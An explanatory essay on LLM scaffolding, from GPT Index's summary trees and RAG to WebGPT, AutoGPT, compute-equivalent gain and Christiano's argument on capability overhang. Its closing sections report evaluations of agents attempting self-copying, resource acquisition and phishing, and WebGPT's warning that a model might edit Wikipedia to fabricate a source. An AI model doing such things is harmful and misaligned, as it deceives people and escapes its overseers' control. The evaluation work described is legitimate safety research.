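The comparison with 1,000 calls slightly overstates the tree's advantage. GPT-3 has to summarise ten chunks in one prompt, so each chunk can be only about 350 tokens long. A program that read everything in equally full prompts would need 100 calls. At GPT-3's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, a full call cost about 8 cents. Building the tree would then cost about $9 and each question 33 cents. Reading everything would cost about $8 per question, so the tree would be cheaper overall from the second question on.

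### Wrong branches and borrowed knowledge

If GPT-3 makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the right chunk only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A million chunks would require six choices and lower the figure to 53%. The first version only moved down the tree, so it could not recover from a wrong choice. A summary could also leave out the detail needed to answer a question.

Liu acknowledged these problems. Under the heading "Does this actually work?", he answered "Kind of", and wrote that the tool handled simple questions, such as what the narrator of *The Great Gatsby* did after getting back to Chicago. He also tested it on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, asking what Graham did after Y Combinator. GPT-3 often reasoned correctly that he had decided to try painting, but then gave the number of a completely different branch.

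A second test used the Wikipedia article on New York City and cost about $0.40 per question, the price of roughly five full calls. When Liu asked which airports were in the city, GPT-3 followed the wrong branch but still gave the right answer, because it had learned the answer in training. A correct answer about a famous city is therefore little evidence that the index works, and private documents would make a better test.

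### Embedding search

There was already a simpler way to find relevant text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program computes an embedding for each chunk in advance and stores them in a vector store, a database for such lists. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding too and finds the closest chunks, often by cosine similarity:

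```
similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)
```

Here q and c are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lengths of the two embeddings when drawn as arrows. A question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to a chunk at (4, 3) and of 0 to one at (4, −3). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The program puts the text of the most similar chunks into a prompt, which the language model uses to answer the question.

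Adding retrieved text to a prompt in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The look-up system that beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions was an early example. A tree search is also a form of RAG, but it uses GPT-3 to select the text by reading summaries instead of comparing embeddings numerically.

Liu knew about embeddings from working on recommendations at Quora, and deliberately left them out. He told Latent Space that they felt "external" to the language model, and that he wanted to see whether a model could organise and navigate information on its own. He described the project as a design exercise that was not meant to compete with existing methods.

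| For 1,000 chunks | Tree of summaries | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 110 GPT-3 calls | 1,000 embeddings |
| GPT-3 calls per question | 4 | 1 |
| What a correct answer needs | Three right choices in a row | The right chunk among the closest few |

Basic embedding search compares the question with all 1,000 chunks, which takes a computer far less time than GPT-3 needs to answer one prompt. The search is therefore fast, even though it should be slower by Liu's log N argument. Because there is only one search step, errors also don't build up from level to level.

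Developers using Liu's package soon preferred embeddings. The package added them in December 2022, when Liu began to consider speed and cost. On 1 January 2023, the project's GitHub page still used a tree as its first example, but the instructions for version 0.3.3 of Liu's *GPT Index* (2022) used a simple vector index. In Exploding Gradients' *The Past, Present and Future of LlamaIndex*, an interview from spring 2023, Liu said that the tree had made more errors as it grew deeper and larger, and that most people now started with embeddings.

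He also warned against relying on embeddings alone. They work well when one passage contains the answer, but less well when the answer is spread across a text. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How did Cinderella reach her happy ending?", which a few short passages of the fairy tale cannot answer.

Liu's package also had a list index for such questions, in which GPT-3 read the chunks in order and revised its answer as it went, according to the *GPT Index* 0.1.0 entry on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. This avoided the risk of choosing the wrong chunk, but GPT-3 again had to read everything. For its keyword table, the package had GPT-3 extract keywords from every chunk and from the question, then matched them.

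### Later tests of summary trees

Researchers later tested Liu's idea with better models. *Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) describes MemWalker, which also builds a tree of summaries and has a language model choose a branch at each level. Unlike Liu's first version, MemWalker lets the model go back up if a branch looks wrong and carry information from earlier summaries with it.

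Chen and colleagues used Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter model with a window of 4,096 tokens. On texts of at least 6,000 to 12,000 tokens, depending on the dataset, the methods answered these shares of questions correctly:

| Method | Stories | TV and film scripts | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 64.8% | 62.2% | 52.1% |
| Keeping only the start of the text | 64.8% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
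| Keeping only the end of the text | 72.5% | 63.1% | 50.0% |
| MemWalker | 73.6% | 64.5% | 60.4% |

MemWalker beat embedding search on all three sets. Its lead over the better truncation method was much smaller, only 1.1 points on the stories. The full sets contained 101 to 306 questions each. If a model can do nearly as well without half of a story, the questions are probably not a demanding test of searching long texts.

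Going back up the tree was useful, as the model did so on 15% to 19% of questions and then answered 60% to 79% of those correctly. The model's ability also mattered. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model scored only 39.6% on the full set of stories, though its score rose to 48.1% when it chose branches without first writing out its reasoning. This fits Liu's later view that models before GPT-4 were too unreliable for complex reasoning.

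The tree saved less reading than log N scaling would suggest. On average, MemWalker read 63% to 69% as many tokens as the original text contained, including summaries. The texts were short enough that a few chunks and summaries added up to most of their length, so the saving might be larger for much longer texts.

RAPTOR, Sarthi and colleagues' system, also uses a tree of summaries but doesn't have to search it level by level. It groups chunks by meaning, so a summary can combine passages from distant parts of a text, while Liu's tree grouped neighbouring chunks. It computes an embedding for every chunk and every summary. In Sarthi and colleagues' trial on 20 documents, searching all the levels at once consistently did better than going down the tree one level at a time. Both methods chose text by embedding, so going down the tree was a disadvantage even without GPT-3's mistakes in picking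 numbers.

The summaries are less clearly worth making. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) rebuilt RAPTOR over five books and tested it on 113 questions. When each summary counted only towards the chapter it mostly covered, RAPTOR's accuracy was not significantly higher than that of a plain embedding search (p = 0.29). With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) raises a different objection, that a model using MemWalker may have trouble going back up from the end of one branch to reach a related passage on another.

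### From GPT Index to LlamaIndex

GPT Index was built partly on LangChain. Within weeks of LangChain's release, Liu's installation notes listed it as one of three main outside packages, along with OpenAI's library and transformers, a library of language-processing tools. Version 0.8.22, from September 2023, still required LangChain, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-index*.

By then the project had a new name, llama-index. The first release under that name was on 16 February 2023, according to the release history in Liu's *llama-index 0.14.19* (2026), and the package under the old name received updates until that October. Liu left Robust Intelligence in early March. He had planned to start a company working with video data, but investors told him that market was crowded and were more interested in his side project.

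LlamaIndex (2023) reports that the company incorporated in April 2023, raised $8.5 million in June and had nearly 900,000 downloads a month by November. Early in 2026 it put monthly downloads at 5.2 million. Automated systems often install the same package repeatedly, so download counts are far higher than the number of users.

The tree had little to do with the project's growth. Liu found that developers wanted to use GPT-3 on their own data, and he thought this problem attracted them even though his solution was "kind of like primitive". The package added loaders for Notion, Slack and Google Drive in December 2022. In February 2023, the project opened LlamaHub, a collection of loaders that other developers could add to. It had more than 200 loaders within eight months.

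Liu called RAG "just a hack", but a very good one. People choose the chunk size, the search method and the number of results by hand, whereas training could adjust all the parts of a system together. As an alternative, he generated questions and answers about a text and fine-tuned an OpenAI model on them in his spare time, but this did not work well. He still expected fine-tuning to become more important eventually. RAG, however, needed no training, and developers could see exactly which text the model had received. Companies could also control which documents each user could search, which is much harder to do with information stored in a model's weights.

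### What longer windows changed

Around the end of 2022, Liu worried that larger context windows would make his company unnecessary. Windows have since grown much larger. GPT-4 Turbo had a 128,000-token window in November 2023, and Gemini 3 Flash, which LlamaIndex used in tests in 2026, has a million-token window. The 1,000 chunks in the example above total about 350,000 tokens, so a program can now send them all in one call without an index.

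Putting the whole text in the context window is often the simplest solution for a single book or a few reports. It is less efficient for many questions, because each call has to process the whole text again unless the provider can reuse earlier computation. Company archives can also be far too large. Liu's example of 50 gigabytes of data would fill about 12,500 windows of a million tokens each, assuming about four characters per token.

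Models also tend to use long prompts less well than short ones, a problem researchers call context rot. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) shows that the problem varies with the task. Frontier models can reliably find one phrase in a million tokens, but do much worse on far shorter texts when the answer depends on almost every line.

One remedy is to keep the long text out of the prompt. A program stores it in a Python variable and gives the model only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code that searches the text or splits it into pieces, and the code can call a language model on each piece. The model receives a shortened printout of the results, writes more code, and repeats this until it has an answer.

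Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the text. One task required combining facts from a collection of 1,000 documents. Another, OOLONG, required classifying and counting nearly all the entries in a dataset, and OOLONG-Pairs required comparing nearly all pairs of entries.

| Method | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
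| *Input length in tokens* | *6–11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Summarising as the window fills | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on OOLONG-Pairs, where the measure also penalises wrong pairs. The whole OOLONG-Pairs input fit in GPT-5's context window, but the model still failed almost completely, so a larger window would not have helped. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the recursive model at finding facts in documents, which suggests that access to the text as a file was enough for that task. Calling a model on each piece made the most difference when the answer depended on comparing all the entries. The summary-based method was at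 a disadvantage because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

Liu's tree had to summarise a text before anyone asked a question about it. A recursive model divides the text after receiving the question, so it can look for a detail that a general summary would omit. It can also try again if the first search finds nothing. Its cost is less predictable, though. Questions about the 1,000 documents cost $0.99 on average, but some runs cost much more, and Zhang and colleagues had no safeguard against a model making too many calls.

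### Agents that search files

Coding agents have made a simpler method popular, in which a model searches and opens files much as a person would. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) found that agents with only basic keyword search reached over 90% of the performance of RAG systems. In LlamaIndex's *Did Filesystem Tools Kill Vector Search?*, a file-searching agent answered questions about five research papers. A second model graded its answers 8.4 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 6.4 for a RAG system, but the agent was slower, taking 11.2 seconds per question to the RAG system's 7.4.

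That test had only five questions, and the RAG system could use only one retrieved chunk per answer, while the agent could read whole papers. With 100 and then 1,000 paper abstracts, the result reversed, and the RAG system was slightly more accurate and much faster. But the RAG system had switched from embeddings to keyword search for these larger tests, so the results are not evidence for vector search in particular.

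Companies now often combine the two methods. Mistral's *agentic search* supplements a customer's existing search index with tools for opening and moving around documents. Mistral, which sells the product, reports that this raised correctness on questions about financial filings from 26.7% to 86%. LlamaIndex's *announcing retrieval harness* describes a similar product that starts with a combined vector and keyword search and then lets an agent explore the documents.

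Liu's company, LlamaIndex, no longer concentrates on the framework. Interviewed in Bronsdon's *The AI Framework Era Is Over* (2026), Liu argues that the quality of the information a model receives will matter more than the code around the model. The company writes that chunking and indexing have become less critical, and that developers need fewer ready-made parts now that coding agents can write the code for them. Its main business is LlamaParse, which converts PDFs, spreadsheets and other documents into text that models can use. Early users of the framework had often built chatbots to answer questions about PDFs. Existing conversion tools misaligned tables and ignored charts, so the chatbots gave incomplete or invented answers even when the search worked well.

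## Did cheap composition spread capabilities beyond the laboratories?

Natbot, LangChain, Dust and GPT Index all came from people who built on GPT-3 without changing its weights. If such people could make a released model do much more than its developer had seen it do, a laboratory's tests before release would understate what the model could do afterwards. The argument that they could do so runs as follows:

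1. Released models had latent capabilities, things a model can do under the right prompt or scaffold but does not show by default.
2. Scaffolds drew some of these capabilities out.
3. Scaffolds cost little to write and copy.
4. People outside the laboratories could therefore raise what a released model did.

The first premise requires cases in which an ability is latent, meaning that a model can do something but fails at it by default. Many builders believed something like this. Dust, for example, started from the view that companies underused existing models. But an ability can be underused without being latent. In 2021, GPT-3 could summarise a page from a short prompt, whether or not a given company had tried it.

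### Two facts and one wrong answer

The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues found in GPT-3, provides such cases. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but still get the combined question wrong:

```
x → f(x)          right    (book → author)
f(x) → g(f(x))    right    (author → year of birth)
x → g(f(x))       wrong    (book → year of birth)
```

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested more kinds of task, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and found the same gap in newer models.

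If a model can already produce both facts that a question depends on, it may need only a prompt that gets it to write down the first one. This was mostly true of Self-Ask on Bamboogle, where adding a search engine made little difference. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the improvement came from the search engine.

A laboratory trying to predict what others will do with its model can look for latent abilities by trying prompts, but the abilities that tools add may depend on tools nobody has built yet.

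The choice of scaffold often mattered less than having the model write out its steps at all. Self-Ask beat chain-of-thought prompting by 11.2 percentage points on Bamboogle but by only 0.2 and 1.2 points on two other sets of questions, though *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes the lead on all three as a few points. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no code beyond a single call to the model, so much of the hidden ability was available to anyone who could write a prompt.

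These results support the first two premises together but can't test either one separately. People can identify a latent capability only after a prompt or scaffold has brought it out, so nobody knows how much undiscovered capability remains in a model after they have tried the familiar methods.

### WebGPT and its 6,000 demonstrations

WebGPT is the closest thing to a test of the whole argument, because OpenAI built it by training a model and an outsider later built a similar system by prompting one. It was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described it in *WebGPT*, which OpenAI published in December 2021.

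At each step, the program gave the model a written summary containing the question, the passages quoted so far, past actions, the visible part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model responded with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, quoting a passage or stopping. The program carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, the model received the question and the quoted passages and wrote its answer.

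WebGPT was already an agent nine months before natbot. Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use their browser because it would not know the format of the commands. They had people answer questions with the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

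People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. Nakano and colleagues used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model rated highest.

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new judges who had not seen their detailed criteria. On TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

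Much of this success came from choosing among many answers. In 68% of cases, judges preferred the 64-answer version to the same fine-tuned model answering once. Nakano and colleagues note that imitation alone should not produce answers better than the demonstrators', so they credit the human comparisons for that result.

WebGPT could still give convincing wrong answers. In an example chosen to show a failure, it was asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. It relied on a poor source and answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues worried that references would lead people to trust such answers too much.

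### Polu's version made with prompts

On 31 October 2022, Stanislas Polu announced a Dust app that he described as WebGPT reproduced through prompting alone. It worked in a fixed order:

1. The program searches Google and keeps the first three results.
2. A browser running on Replit, a coding site, fetches the text of each page.
3. A model call for each page cleans up the text and summarises it.
4. A last call writes an answer with references, using the three summaries.

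Text-davinci-002 summarised pages well without examples. The last step failed completely without examples but worked with two. Polu suggested that builders could often use structure and tools instead of training data, and promised to test the app on WebGPT's benchmarks to confirm this. He does not seem to have published any results.

| | WebGPT | Polu's app |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, fine-tuned to browse | text-davinci-002, prompted |
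| Human examples for this task | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | Two solved examples |
| Choice of pages | The model searches, follows links and picks quotations | The program takes the first three results |
| Answers generated per question | 64 | 1 |
| Published evaluation | Human comparisons and TruthfulQA | Apparently none |

Without an evaluation, "reproduced" can only mean that Polu's app did the same kind of job as WebGPT. The app made four model calls per question, while WebGPT could make up to 6,464 if each of its 64 attempts used all 100 actions and then wrote an answer. WebGPT could also search again after a poor result, but the app could use only what the first three pages contained. The two may have done similarly well on questions that a top search result answers directly, but the app was probably worse when a good answer required several searches.

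The app also relied on human examples more than the table suggests. OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and Polu suspected that this training had included many summaries. If so, OpenAI had paid for the examples once, when training a general model, and Polu could use that model for two cents per 1,000 tokens.

Other builders used prompts in place of training. Natbot's prompt listed its browser commands, which taught GPT-3 their format but not how to use them reliably. In October 2022, Riley Goodside published a longer version of the prompt that had GPT-3 write Python. *You are GPT-3* (2022) says this version added string operations and Wikipedia look-ups to accurate arithmetic. Self-Ask gave GPT-3 access to Google the same month. The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* notes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had already introduced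 chatbots that could look things up. Outsiders were therefore mostly catching up with the laboratories in this area, at much lower cost.

### The price of a call

When OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 in October 2020, the cheapest paid plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, according to The Next Web. Developers also had to join a waiting list. OpenAI removed the list on 18 November 2021, a month after *AI Chains* appeared, and let anyone in a supported country sign up (OpenAI, 2021). By then, tens of thousands of developers were using its models.

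Prices fell the next year. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (2022), a forum post signed by Angela of OpenAI, announced that Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, would cost a third as much from 1 September. Analytics India Magazine (2022) reported that new users also received $18 of free credit to spend in their first three months. The last column below shows how many calls of 4,000 tokens $18 would buy.

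| Model and date | Price per 1,000 tokens | Full calls for $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci, August 2022 | $0.06 | 75 |
| Davinci, September 2022 | $0.02 | 225 |
| ChatGPT's model, March 2023 | $0.002 | 2,250 |

At the September price, a question to Polu's app would cost at most 32 cents, if all four calls filled the context window. The free credit would cover at least 56 questions, so someone could build and try a similar app without paying for the model.

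OpenAI's price cut did not apply to fine-tuned models, which one developer on the forum called "the real wallet eaters", so it made prompting cheaper relative to fine-tuning. A competitor, Eteria, offered the openly released model BLOOM for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens, according to The Decoder. That was less than OpenAI's old price but twice its new one, and Eteria still had a waiting list.

Copying a published method could take only weeks. Ofir Press announced Self-Ask on Twitter on 4 October 2022, and Press and colleagues' paper came out on 7 October. By his own account to Latent Space, Chase included the method in the first release of LangChain, which he first tweeted about around 24 October. About 17 days after the paper came out, programmers could install Self-Ask as part of a Python package without having read the paper.

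Self-Ask was easy to copy, since it consisted of a prompt and a short loop. About ten months passed between WebGPT and Polu's version, which left out most of the browsing. The early copiers also had more relevant experience than most people. Friedman had run GitHub, and Chase and Liu had worked together at a machine-learning startup. The evidence for the third premise is good if "little" means little money and a few weeks of a skilled programmer's time.

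### What the laboratories still controlled

All of these builders depended on a model that somebody else owned, so a copied scaffold was useful only as long as its user could still call a suitable model. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and monitored how developers used its models. It banned malware, spam, political campaigning and several other uses. It could also withdraw a model, and by 2023 it was retiring the completion models that people had written the first scaffolds for.

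Developers outside the laboratories gained new capabilities, but those who used OpenAI's hosted models depended on the company and were subject to its review and monitoring. Developers who ran openly released models on their own computers had no such oversight, though in 2022 those models were usually weaker or expensive to run.

Another objection is that the models themselves were improving. Chase found OpenAI's first Davinci model "cool" but "not amazing", because it took a lot of work to get anything out of it. He noticed that an upgrade from around February 2022, which OpenAI had barely publicised, was much better. If LangChain had appeared a year earlier, its chains would have run on a much worse model.

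ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes the growth of scaffolding still harder to interpret, because it brought LangChain many users who wanted to build chatbots. In March 2023 OpenAI also began offering developers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. Download counts from this period therefore can't show how much scaffolds improved results. The tests of Self-Ask and ReAct can, because they kept the model fixed. Scaffolds raised scores on some tasks in these tests, but that doesn't show that they caused the boom in products.

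### AutoGPT, popular before it worked

AutoGPT, released in spring 2023, was the most visible attempt to get more out of a released model. It had internet access and prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, save them to memory and carry them out. In April it was the top trending project on GitHub. According to Latent Space, its creator had never released an open-source project before, which illustrates how little experience a popular scaffold required.

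AutoGPT is a much worse example of a scaffold increasing what a model could do. Users reported that it strayed from its task and that they had to watch it in case it got stuck in a loop. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that it had so far accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he expected rapid improvement because nobody had tried the obvious fixes.

Some of AutoGPT's trouble came from its scaffold. Voyager, a program that had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft, did much better at the game than AutoGPT. It chose tasks suited to its current abilities, wrote code for each new skill and saved the code in a library, so that it could use simple skills to build harder ones. Removing individual parts of the program made it perform worse. But Minecraft, with its programming interface and clear record of progress, is an easier setting than the open internet, so Voyager's success does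 not show that a better-written AutoGPT would have been useful in 2023.

AutoGPT's failure is evidence against the claim that anybody can get a capable worker by adding a simple loop to a strong model. It doesn't undermine the weaker claim that simple scaffolding can help with narrower tasks, since Self-Ask and similar methods had already improved results on them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare. Five more points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than five points on a trivia test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

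```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

C is the computation used to train a model. C′ is the computation needed to train a plain model that does as well as the first model does with the improvement. If a scaffold lets a model match one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, an agent that explores several possible actions at each step, tests the results and returns to the promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. They estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train, so they judge the gain from LATS equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation. But LATS used far more computation when it ran, because it tried five actions at each of up to eight levels, with two model calls per action,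 for a total of up to 80 calls instead of one.

The survey covered fine-tuning as well as scaffolding. The estimates below are for particular benchmarks, and costs are given as multiples of the original model's.

| Method | Changes weights? | Gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
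| Chain of thought | No | 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS agent | No | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| WebGPT, one answer | Yes | About 13 | About 0.01% | The same |
| Toolformer, trained to use tools | Yes | From none to over 20 | About 0.1% | The same |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Trains a second model | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

WebGPT's running cost seems to leave out the browsing, which could take up to 100 calls.

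Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Additional training at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, which many companies and some individuals could afford. This figure excludes labour, such as the work of the people who wrote WebGPT's demonstrations. Prompting and scaffolding instead add to the cost of each use. An eightyfold increase in that cost matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers but hardly at all to someone who needs one difficult task done.

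The individual estimates are weakly supported. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from papers whose writers had reason to choose tests that favored their methods. Many of the models they compared had not been trained in the most efficient way for their size, which can inflate the gain. When they re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with data from newer models, they got much lower figures.

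A very high ratio can also mean that training a larger model doesn't help. Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching WebGPT with several answers on TruthfulQA would take more than 220 times the training computation. But *WebGPT* reports that GPT-3's share of true and informative answers did not rise with model size. If larger models do no better, no amount of extra training computation can match the improvement, and the ratio is meaningless.

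The measure works least well for agents, which matter most to the argument. A model alone can't browse the web or run code, so an agent's performance often can't be compared with that of the model alone. Of the three kinds of scaffolding in the survey, only agents had enough data for an estimate, and that estimate came from programming problems that a model could also attempt in a single call. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different agents on the same tasks, but found little such data in 2023.

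### One model in different scaffolds

More recent experiments have made that comparison and sometimes found large differences. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 4.8 in an ordinary coding agent and 58.0 in Zhang and colleagues' recursive program, where a smaller model did some of the work. Someone who tested GPT-5 only in the coding agent would have concluded that it could hardly do the task.

A badly designed scaffold can also hide an ability that a model shows without it. This happened when Bu and colleagues' chains did not pass the original mathematics problem to later steps.

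The choice matters much less for work that strong models already do well in one call. Zettl and Gosmar's chain solved no more programming tasks than a single call to the same model, and in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* the benefit of a separate planner almost disappeared with the strongest model.

How much a scaffold adds depends on how badly a single call suits the task, so averaging these results into one figure would be misleading. As models have improved, single calls have become suitable for more tasks. People outside the laboratories can still improve what a strong model does, but they increasingly have to find tasks on which the usual way of running it fails.

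### Is it safer to improve agents early?

If scaffolds can reveal new abilities in an existing model, it is unclear whether people concerned about safety should help improve them. Paul Christiano discussed this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He mainly argued that publishing what agents can and cannot do reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. He was less sure about improving agents, but tentatively guessed that this was good for safety too.

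One of Christiano's reasons concerns capability overhang, the gap between what people currently get from a model and what they could get with a little more effort. Laboratories were spending billions of dollars on larger models in 2023. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump in capability. Christiano called such neglected improvements "dry tinder". Finding them early would leave fewer to find when models are more powerful and mistakes more dangerous.

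He put rough numbers on this. Speeding up AI by one day now through better agents might slow it by half a day later, because some easy improvements would already be gone. A day of safety research at that later stage might be worth twice as much as a day now, since researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Measured in present days, this gives:

```
(0.5 days regained × 2) − 1 day lost = 0
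```

On these figures, the two effects cancel out. Christiano thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days regained was reasonable, which would put the result between −1 and +0.8. He thought later days were worth even more for policy, because governments react to what AI systems can visibly do, and this would make the balance more favourable. All of these figures are one person's guesses.

His other reason was that agents made from language models seemed unusually safe. Their parts do tasks that people understand, and the parts communicate in readable text. A better scaffold would also let a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thought a weaker model was less likely to deceive its developers. This is close to Ought's argument for supervising the process.

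Commenters on the post disagreed with several steps in its argument. One doubted that splitting up tasks improved results much beyond what good prompting could do, and cited AutoGPT's failure. This commenter expected that training models end to end on complicated tasks would be the quickest route to capable agents, and that it would make the models harder to inspect. Christiano replied that chains of thought, simple task splitting and tool use already mattered, and offered to bet that their advantage would grow.

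Others questioned the overhang argument. People who practise building agents now will be better at it when stronger models arrive, so early work could also speed up later progress. Christiano had considered this and thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite. Another commenter noted that the calculation assumes the next large improvement won't itself be catastrophic. If it might be, a day lost now could count for much more than one day.

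Later developments partly contradict Christiano's second reason. Laboratories now train models directly to use tools and computers, and developers leave most decisions to the model, much as the first commenter expected. These models' written reasoning has also become harder to monitor. But they still call tools through a program that can log every call, so the agents are less opaque than they might have been. Nobody has measured whether early work on scaffolds slowed later progress, and it is unclear how anyone could.

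Christiano also doubted that any one person's decision to publish made much difference. Several people had discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but few others had access to the model and the method did not yet work well. He thought LangChain and AutoGPT had likewise "caught on before they actually work in practice", after several people had developed similar tools. If he is right, keeping a scaffold secret delays others very little. Outsiders also did not depend on a few gifted programmers, which favours the diffusion argument.

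### Testing a model that others will build on

A test of the model alone can miss what people will do with it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, therefore built agents around the models they tested to see whether the agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. By Davidson and colleagues' account, the four agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password among a computer's files, but none completed harder ones such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. One researched a person online and drafted a phishing email, though it made serious mistakes.

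A failure of this kind shows only that those four agents could not do the task in 2023. Another agent using the same model might have succeeded. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should test a model with the best prompts, tools and scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what it can do.

They also recommended a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 rules applied such a buffer. A model passed a task if it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and met the threshold for the whole test if it passed at least half the tasks. The low bar is sensible because a scaffold can repeat attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, although someone still has to recognise the success.

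It is hard to know how large a buffer should be. Estimates of compute-equivalent gain could help, since a gain of 10 would suggest preparing for what a model trained with ten times the computation could do. But gains vary so much between tasks that a buffer large enough for programming may be far too small for another task. Nobody knows how large the combined gain from several improvements would be, though Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns.

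A developer that hosts its model can rely less on the buffer, because it can watch how customers use the model and cut off a dangerous application. It can't do this once it releases the weights. Rules that apply only to very large training runs have a similar weakness, since they don't cover a scaffold or a few thousand dollars of additional training.

The WebGPT paper contains an early example of a safety judgement that depended on the scaffold. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from the model's web access very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They warned that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They also wrote that more capable models should need stronger evidence of safety before getting web access. Nine months later, natbot let anyone with an OpenAI account have GPT-3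 type into forms on the live web.
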